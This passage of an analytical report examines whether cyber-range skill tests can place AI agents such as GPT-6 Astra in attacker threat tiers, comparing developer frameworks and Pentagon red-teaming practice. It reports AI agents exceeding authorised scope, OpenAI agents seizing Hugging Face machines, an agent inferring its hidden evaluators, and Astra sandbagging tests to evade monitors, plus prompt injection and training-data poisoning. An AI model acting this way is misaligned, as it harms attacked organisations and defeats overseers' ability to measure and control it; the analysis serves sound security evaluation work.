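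Placing an insider is a more plausible use of current AI, because a remote worker already does most of the job through a screen. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that North Korean workers were relying on Claude to pass technical interviews and then do the work, even when they had little programming skill or English. The AI replaced years of training, but the workers still needed a stolen identity, a bank account and an accomplice to keep the laptops. An employer can defeat the scheme by asking new recruits to collect their computers in person.

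### When the AI is the insider

An AI agent may also get inside access without recruiting or deceiving anybody, because the victim installs it. A company that connects an agent to its email, source code and servers gives it access that an outside attacker might need months to obtain. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research what mattered most in AI security. They ranked frameworks for controlling what agents may do third in importance, and research on how an AI system might attack the computers it runs on fifth in cost-effectiveness. Some of the researchers work for companies that sell this kind of protection. The paper discloses this conflict of interest, and RAND asked independent reviewers to check for it.

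An agent with ordinary permissions can learn a good deal about its surroundings, including much of what a human spy would collect first in a new job. In April 2026, AISI placed an open-source agent called OpenClaw in an isolated environment on its research platform and tried to hide the agent's location from it. The agent still identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one of its human operators, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

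The evidence on how often agents misuse their access is mixed. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and concluded that it stayed within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes another OpenAI comparison, in which Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. But in AISI's simulation, Astra attacked out-of-scope software more often than Sol. Socket criticises OpenAI's launch announcement for leaving out these independent findings. The tests gave agents different reasons to exceed their scope, so the results can all be correct. A company can't assume that an agent that behaves well on routine coding tasks will still do so when it gets stuck on a hard one.

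Even if an agent seriously exceeded its permissions in only one task out of 10,000, a company that gave it 54,000 tasks should expect about five such cases. The company can at least record everything an agent does and withdraw its access in seconds, which it can't do with a person who has memorised a password. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic claimed that its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour in AISI's July test immediately. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, and AISI noticed it on 28 July.

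If threat tiers rank what an AI model itself can do, they should leave out any inside access a company gives it. Suppose two companies install the same model. One lets it read only public documents, and the other makes it an administrator on every server. The model is equally skilled at both companies, but it could do almost no damage at the first and enormous damage at the second. That difference comes from the companies' choices, and the model can't take its access to the next victim.

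Defenders still have good reason to count access granted by an employer. RAND includes the disgruntled researcher's access because his employer needs to know how much protection it needs against him. A company planning its security should likewise consider the damage each of its agents could do with the permissions it has. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents started by misusing the company's own package system, so restricting what they could do there might have prevented the attack regardless of their skill.

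The answer changes when an outsider arranges the access. An attacker might send a company's agent a message with hidden instructions and take over permissions the company had granted for other purposes. The attacker deserves credit for the deception, but its gains still depend on what the company allowed the agent to do. Corrupting a model before companies install it is closer to SolarWinds, because the same alteration could reach every customer. AISI's work with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute suggests that corrupting a model through its training data may be easier than researchers had believed. Access gained through a corrupted model belongs to the attacker as much as the Soviet devices in the typewriters did, even though each victim chose to install the product.

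## Whether a skill test can place an AI in a tier

The inside access an AI agent has depends on who installs it, and its money, servers and legal cover depend on who runs it. None of these belongs to the model itself. They are the basis of an argument that a skill test alone can't put an AI system in a top threat tier:

1. A top-tier attacker has both great skill and extensive non-skill attributes, such as staff, infrastructure and access.
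2. In a skill test, the tester decides what the agent has apart from its skill, and gives every agent the same.
3. A test can't show whether an agent has, or could get, something that the tester gives to all of them.
4. A pass therefore shows, at most, that the agent has the skill of a top-tier attacker.

The first premise comes from the definitions of the tiers. In the Defense Science Board's ranking, a state can move from Tier V to Tier VI by gaining money, people and equipment, and no test score would reveal the change. The second premise describes AISI's ranges well, but testers don't always control what agents get. OpenAI's agents took some of Hugging Face's machines, which OpenAI never meant them to have.

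To illustrate the third premise, suppose a state's hacking team and a lone expert with no resources would each pass a test 95% of the time, while a novice would pass 5% of the time. If an unknown attacker passes, that is strong evidence of skill, because the lone expert is 19 times as likely to pass as the novice. But the state's team and the lone expert are equally likely to pass, so a tester who thought them equally probable before the test should still think so afterward.

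The argument applies only to tiers that require more than skill. A talented person working alone could reach the board's Tier III by finding zero-days and hiding software well, so a test could show that an agent belongs there. GPT-6 Astra has found zero-days in laboratory tests, but its record on evading detection is much weaker.

### What a failure shows

A failed test is just as hard to interpret, because the agent may lack the skill or the tester may have stopped it too soon. GPT-5.5 couldn't reliably solve one of AISI's longest tasks under the usual token cap, but solved it every time without the cap. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes an experiment in which the model took 29 hours to build its first working exploit for a web browser. With a 24-hour limit, the same model would have failed.

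A model's score also depends on how many attempts it gets. Zhang points out that developers have to choose between measures such as pass@5, which counts a task as solved if the model succeeds at least once in five attempts, and pass@100, which allows a hundred. An agent with a 2% chance of success per attempt would solve the task about 10% of the time in five attempts and about 87% of the time in a hundred. Which figure is more realistic depends on whether the attacker can pay for a hundred attempts and whether the victim would notice the early ones.

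A model might also fail a test on purpose. When researchers pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, OpenAI found that the model could deliberately underperform in tests without being caught. OpenAI has not reported that the model does this unprompted in its cyber tests, but the finding makes a low score weaker evidence of low ability.

David Krueger, a professor of machine learning whom Zhang quotes, told a Canadian parliamentary committee in February 2026 that current tests can show an AI system is dangerous but can't show it is safe. The second claim is right when an agent fails a test under a tight budget, but too pessimistic when it fails despite far more help than any plausible attacker could give it.

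### Could skill supply the missing resources?

One objection is that the argument separates skill from resources too sharply. A skilled hacker can steal money, take over other people's servers, find zero-days and break in without a foothold. He could use the stolen money to hire someone to carry a device into a building. Under RAND's definitions, skill can already make up for missing staff.

The evidence for this objection has grown stronger. A state may buy a browser exploit or spend months developing one, while GPT-6 Astra built one in less than two days. The agents that attacked Hugging Face obtained computers, passwords and a means of communication that nobody had given them.

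Obtaining resources is a separate ability, which the usual skill test doesn't measure. Suppose an agent always succeeds on a cyber range, but in a real attack it would first have to open accounts, obtain servers and gain a foothold. If it has an 80% chance at each of these three steps, it will complete only about 51% of its operations, unless it can retry. A tester could measure this ability by starting the agent with only a budget.

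Skill can't substitute for every resource. Hacking can't get an agent a government's permission to hack, and an agent can't quickly reproduce a relationship with a spy that took ten years to develop. The objection therefore shows that a skilled agent doesn't necessarily lack resources, but it doesn't justify inferring from a score on today's ranges that the agent has them.

### When a state supplies the rest

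A second objection is that a state can supply the resources an agent lacks. An intelligence service already has servers, legal cover, spies and a list of targets, but it may not have enough skilled hackers. If so, a skill test measures exactly what the agent would contribute, and the tester is right to supply the rest. State-linked groups have already used Claude in espionage.

How much AI agents contribute still depends on what the state is short of. Suppose one service has the servers, cover identities and existing access to support 300 operations a year, but only enough hackers for 100, so AI agents could triple its output. Another service also has enough hackers for 100 operations, but its other resources can support only 110, so the same agents would add only ten. The agents would get the same score on a skill test in both cases.

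The objection is strongest for a government with plenty of money and legal authority but few good hackers. A capable agent might move such a country up a tier, which would be a serious change, and a skill test could help predict it. For a country already at the top, the agent mainly allows more operations or frees experts for harder work. In either case the tier describes the state and the agent together, so it shouldn't be assigned to the agent alone.

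### Defenders need to know whether the defence holds

On one view, tiers are only a rough way to predict which defences will fail, and testing an agent against the defence itself is better than arguing about whether the agent resembles a state. Losing patient records harms a hospital whether or not the attacker had spies. If GPT-6.2 Astra can get through a company's network, the company has to fix the network whatever tier the model belongs in.

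This is a good reason to run such tests, but it is also a reason to do without a tier, and it doesn't help anyone assign one. A company could improve on AISI's ranges by letting an agent attack a copy of the company's network with its security team on duty.

Defenders also can't drop tiers entirely, because they have to prepare for attacks they haven't tested. Suppose the company's defences stop the agent. The attack is probably over if a teenager was running it, but an intelligence service may go on to bribe an administrator, tamper with a delivery or wait a year for somebody to make a mistake. The company needs to know which of these attackers to expect before it decides whether to pay for staff vetting and equipment inspections, and it can't learn this from having stopped the agent.

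### One model in three hands

Zhang's six-attribute matrix makes it possible to see how much of an attacker's profile comes from the model. Since the matrix has no row for the model's own hacking ability, the table below replaces its first attribute, skill with AI models, with intrusion skill, meaning what the model can do on a network by itself. Zhang does not propose this scale, which has five levels:

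- Level 1: runs tools that other people wrote.
- Level 2: writes tools for publicly known flaws.
- Level 3: completes long attacks on undefended networks.
- Level 4: finds unknown flaws and exploits them in some hardened software.
- Level 5: reliably defeats hardened targets whose defenders respond.

GPT-6 Astra fits Level 4. The three operators are invented, and each is assumed to have the model without its safeguards. The other five rows use Zhang's tiers.

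| Attribute | Individual | Criminal group | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion skill of the model | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Operator's prior knowledge of hacking | 1 of 5: none | 3 of 5: some specific expertise | 5 of 5: mastery |
| Organisation | 1 of 5: one person | 2 of 5: five people with an informal leader | 5 of 5: 150 people in a lasting institution |
| Infrastructure | 1 of 4: a home computer and public services | 2 of 4: hijacked servers | 4 of 4: large facilities of its own |
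| Finance | 1 of 5: $900 | 3 of 5: $200,000 | 5 of 5: $20 million |
| Time | 2 of 5: three days | 4 of 5: two months | 5 of 5: two years |

Only the first row stays the same. The state's operation fits RAND's OC4 best, since it exceeds that level's staff and budget but falls far short of OC5. The criminal group has fewer people and less money than OC3 describes, but the model could make up for the missing hackers. The individual is the hardest to place, because their money and time match OC1, the amateur level, while the model is far more skilled than any OC1 attacker. They might succeed against a badly defended company, but they would have nothing to fall back on if they failed.

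Even the first row depends partly on the operator. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of cyber tests designed to get round its safety training, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards operate on top of these refusals. An individual using the public version might therefore get much less than Level 4 from it, while a state could have experts work on bypassing the safeguards or try to steal the model.

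The profile can also change when the operator stays the same. Suppose the state gives one officer $5,000 and a week to look for anything useful at a small supplier. The model and the government are the same, but this operation is closer to OC2 than OC4. RAND's definitions therefore assign a tier to the operation, not to the model or the operator. The Defense Science Board ranks attackers by what they can do if they have to, so it assigns the tier to the operator, again not to the model. Under that scheme, the state stays in the top tier even when its officer uses a technique as simple as guessing passwords.

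These profiles also show which granted resources are realistic. Zhang argues that a test can be realistic only relative to a particular attacker. Starting inside the network gives a large advantage to the individual with $900, who would otherwise have to find a way in and might spend all three days failing. The state may have had access to the target for years, so the same starting point is quite realistic for it. The same result on Zero Energy therefore overstates what the individual could do but, apart from the absence of defenders, may be about right or even too low for the state.

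### How the Pentagon tests against attackers it can't fully imitate

The US Department of Defense has faced a similar problem with human testers. It wants to know whether a weapon or network would survive an attack by a foreign state, but its red teams can't spend ten years recruiting spies before each test.

The 2020 edition of the US Defense Department's *Cybersecurity Test and Evaluation Guidebook* divides testing into six phases. In the fifth, a cooperative assessment, testers work openly with the people who run the system to find as many weaknesses as they can. In the sixth, an adversarial assessment, a red team attacks while an ordinary military unit uses and defends the system. The red team must be threat-representative, meaning that it imitates the methods of the adversaries that intelligence analysts expect the system to face. The testers record whether the attackers got in, whether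 the unit noticed, how it responded and whether it could still carry out its mission. A separate 2024 instruction, *DoD Cyber Red Teams*, sets rules for the red teams.

A red team can start as an outsider, as a "nearsider" who is close to the system but has no login, or as an insider with legitimate access. The exercise's controllers, called the white cell, can also give the team access it didn't earn, which testers call a white card. This is useful when the team has run out of time or when a real attack would be dangerous, such as one on an aircraft's controls. If the white cell gives the team an administrator's password, the test can still show how much damage someone with that password could do, but not how hard the password is to get.

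Testers should state these conditions along with the result. A commander who hears that someone disabled a system within a day needs to know whether that person was an insider or an outsider, because the two cases support different conclusions. AISI plans to give agents one starting point outside its next range and one inside, which would allow the same comparison.

These tests have often been less demanding than a state's attack. The US Government Accountability Office, in *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), describes a two-person team that got into a weapon system in an hour and had full control within a day. The office concluded that the Pentagon didn't know the full extent of its weapons' vulnerabilities, partly because the tests had been limited in scope and sophistication. The two testers didn't need a state's resources to get in, but if they had failed, a state might still have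 succeeded.

### The claim a range can support

An AI agent's result could be reported the same way. A range supports a claim about what the agent achieved with particular resources against a particular defence. For Zero Energy, the full claim would be roughly that GPT-6.2 Astra, running without safeguards and given a position inside the network, a prepared attack machine and enough tokens, recovered an administrator credential in 12 of 12 attempts against a hardened network with no security team responding.

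This is longer than "GPT-6.2 Astra beat a hardened network", but it shows which other operators and defences the result applies to. More resources should not make an attacker worse, and a weaker defence should not make the attack harder. A success should therefore apply to any operator with at least the same resources facing a defence no stronger than the one in the test. A failure applies to operators with fewer resources facing a defence at least as strong.

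| Change from the tested conditions | After a success | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
| More resources, weaker defence | Expect success | Unknown |
| Fewer resources, stronger defence | Unknown | Expect failure |
| More resources, stronger defence | Unknown | Unknown |
| Fewer resources, weaker defence | Unknown | Unknown |

The table shows why a success is most informative when the test gives the agent very little, and a failure when the test gives it a great deal. It also shows why nobody can simply convert a range score into a tier, since most real attacks are harder than the range in one way and easier in another. A gang may have no foothold, which makes its job harder, but face a company with years of missing patches, which makes it easier. The range result is a starting point for judging that gang, but the judgement also requires evidence about how well agents gain footholds.

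"Stronger" and "weaker" are also simplifications. Zero Energy had better internal barriers than many companies but no staff watching the alarms. A company with poor barriers and an excellent security team is neither stronger nor weaker than the range overall, so the result doesn't show whether an AI would succeed or fail there.

### How developers describe the attacker

AI developers' safety frameworks usually set thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company promises stronger safeguards. Most thresholds don't specify both the attacker the company has in mind and the resources that attacker has. Zhang examined twelve developers' policies in force on 21 April 2026 and found that five, including Anthropic's, did not describe a cyber attacker at all. The table shows how six of the others described one.

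| Developer and date of policy | Attacker or work described | Resources specified |
|---|---|---|
| Magic, July 2024 | A talented computer science undergraduate | Three months and $1 million of computing |
| Amazon, February 2025 | A moderately skilled attacker, such as someone with undergraduate-level knowledge of hacking | None |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Attackers ranging from low-skilled to expert | "Well-resourced", with no figures |
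| OpenAI, April 2025 | "Professional hackers" and "unilateral actors" | None |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | State attackers | "Well-resourced", with no figures |
| Meta, April 2026 | Discoveries that would take expert teams a month or more on average | The amount of human labour |

Magic's description is the most useful to a tester, who could give an agent $1 million of computing and three months and see what it achieves. But the description doesn't cover infrastructure or access. Meta's threshold measures how much expert work the model saves, so it doesn't need to describe an attacker. Google DeepMind's policy refers to RAND's OC3 level, but in discussing who might steal a model, not who might use one to hack.

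OpenAI's thresholds mainly describe the target and how much help the model needs. In preparing for its current generation of models, OpenAI described a model with "High" cyber ability as one that can do either of two things. It can develop working zero-day exploits that attack well-defended systems remotely, or it can meaningfully assist with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites. The next level, Critical, has two alternative conditions, which OpenAI gives as follows:

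- Working by itself, the model can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many critical systems that are hardened and in real use.
- Given only a general goal, it can plan a new kind of attack on hardened targets and carry it out from start to finish.

Neither condition covers money, staff, infrastructure or how long the attack must last. Stealth is part of the definition of High but not of Critical, although an attack that works from start to finish might require it. A model can therefore reach Critical while resembling a state only in skill. OpenAI's summary of the designation includes the phrase "with the right tools and access", which implies that somebody has to provide them.

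### The evidence behind GPT-6 Astra's Critical rating

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could no longer rule out Critical ability in Astra, which was still in development. On 1 September it made Astra the first model to receive the designation. The main results, with the conditions under which OpenAI and Irregular obtained them, were these:

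| Test | What the testers supplied | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's browser test | Source code, analysis tools, web access and up to 64 helper agents | A widely used, hardened browser | A working exploit chain for the official release after 41 hours |
| OpenAI's operating system test | The same | A hardened operating system | Full control, starting from an ordinary user's account, within 12 hours |
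| OpenAI's Sandbox Bench | Source code and isolated test environments | Software similar to parts of OpenAI's internal systems | 10 of 22 targets; GPT-5.6 Sol managed 1 |
| Irregular's FrontierCyber | An isolated test environment | Real software and hardware | 86 of 226 challenges; Sol managed 34 |
| Irregular's CyScenarioBench | An isolated test environment | Long attack tasks | 9 of 10 solved at least once, with a 59% average success rate |

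The tests of the browser and operating system are the strongest evidence for the first Critical condition. OpenAI's experts supervised Astra for safety and checked its results but were not allowed to give it ideas or steer its research. Astra both found and exploited the flaws. It produced its first browser exploit after 29 hours. That exploit worked on a version that lacked some of the usual protections, and Astra took another 12 hours to adapt it to the official release.

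Both tests also skipped the early steps of a real attack. The browser exploit worked once the browser opened a file, so a real attacker would still have to get the victim to open it. The operating system exploit required access to an ordinary user's account, which a real attacker would have to get first. A state might have solved both problems before it used the model, while an individual might still have to solve them.

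Astra got 100% on ExploitBench, a public benchmark of known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and used a different past flaw from memory instead. Astra may have learned about many of the flaws in training, so its score might have reflected memory as much as skill. OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 serious flaws that became public after the model's training data ended. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this version, and used two previously unknown flaws.

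Whether this meets the first condition depends on the meaning of "many" and "hardened". OpenAI's experts tested one browser and one operating system in depth. Irregular also reported successful attacks on other browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, but it saw none against fully hardened targets, and neither Astra nor Sol solved any of the seven hardest FrontierCyber challenges. OpenAI could reasonably call the browser it tested hardened while Irregular reserved "fully hardened" for something more difficult. The threshold is vague, so the designation was a judgement, and it was a cautious one because it led to stronger safeguards.

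The evidence for the second condition was weaker in September. CyScenarioBench tested long attacks, but a 59% success rate in an isolated test environment doesn't show that the model can carry out a new attack on a hardened organisation from start to finish. Zero Energy later came closer to showing this, since Astra found its own route through a hardened network, but Astra started inside the network and stopped at a credential.

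OpenAI has since given the same rating to GPT-6 Cyber, a model specialised in finding and exploiting flaws, and released it to a small group of vetted customers. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating*, OpenAI's researchers used it to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in Firefox and to help develop exploits for 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system. Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* adds that it found 40.3% of the vulnerabilities in a test that didn't provide source code, more than GPT-6 Astra. Withholding the code makes the test more realistic in one respect, because the makers of many products a spy would want to attack don't publish theirs.

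OpenAI does consider resources, but mostly after it has rated the model. When planning safeguards, it assesses risk "at the operation and campaign level" for both small operations and well-resourced attackers. It asks whether Astra reduces the expertise, time, cost or effort needed to find flaws, build exploits and sustain an intrusion. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* also counts lowering the barriers to entry for attackers as a cyber risk. What the model changes for an operator differs between an individual, a gang and a state.

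The answers also depend on the attack. One of OpenAI's three catastrophic scenarios is a self-spreading exploit for widely used software, which could do enormous damage even if the attacker had few people, little money and no plan to stay hidden. Another, an intrusion into the international financial system that causes billions of dollars of losses, would probably require much more knowledge of the victims and perhaps months of access. The skills behind a Critical rating would therefore cover less of what that attacker needs.

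These definitions may soon change. The Critical threshold comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework. A revised threshold could keep the current description of the target and also specify what the tester supplied, who was defending and how long the attack had to last.
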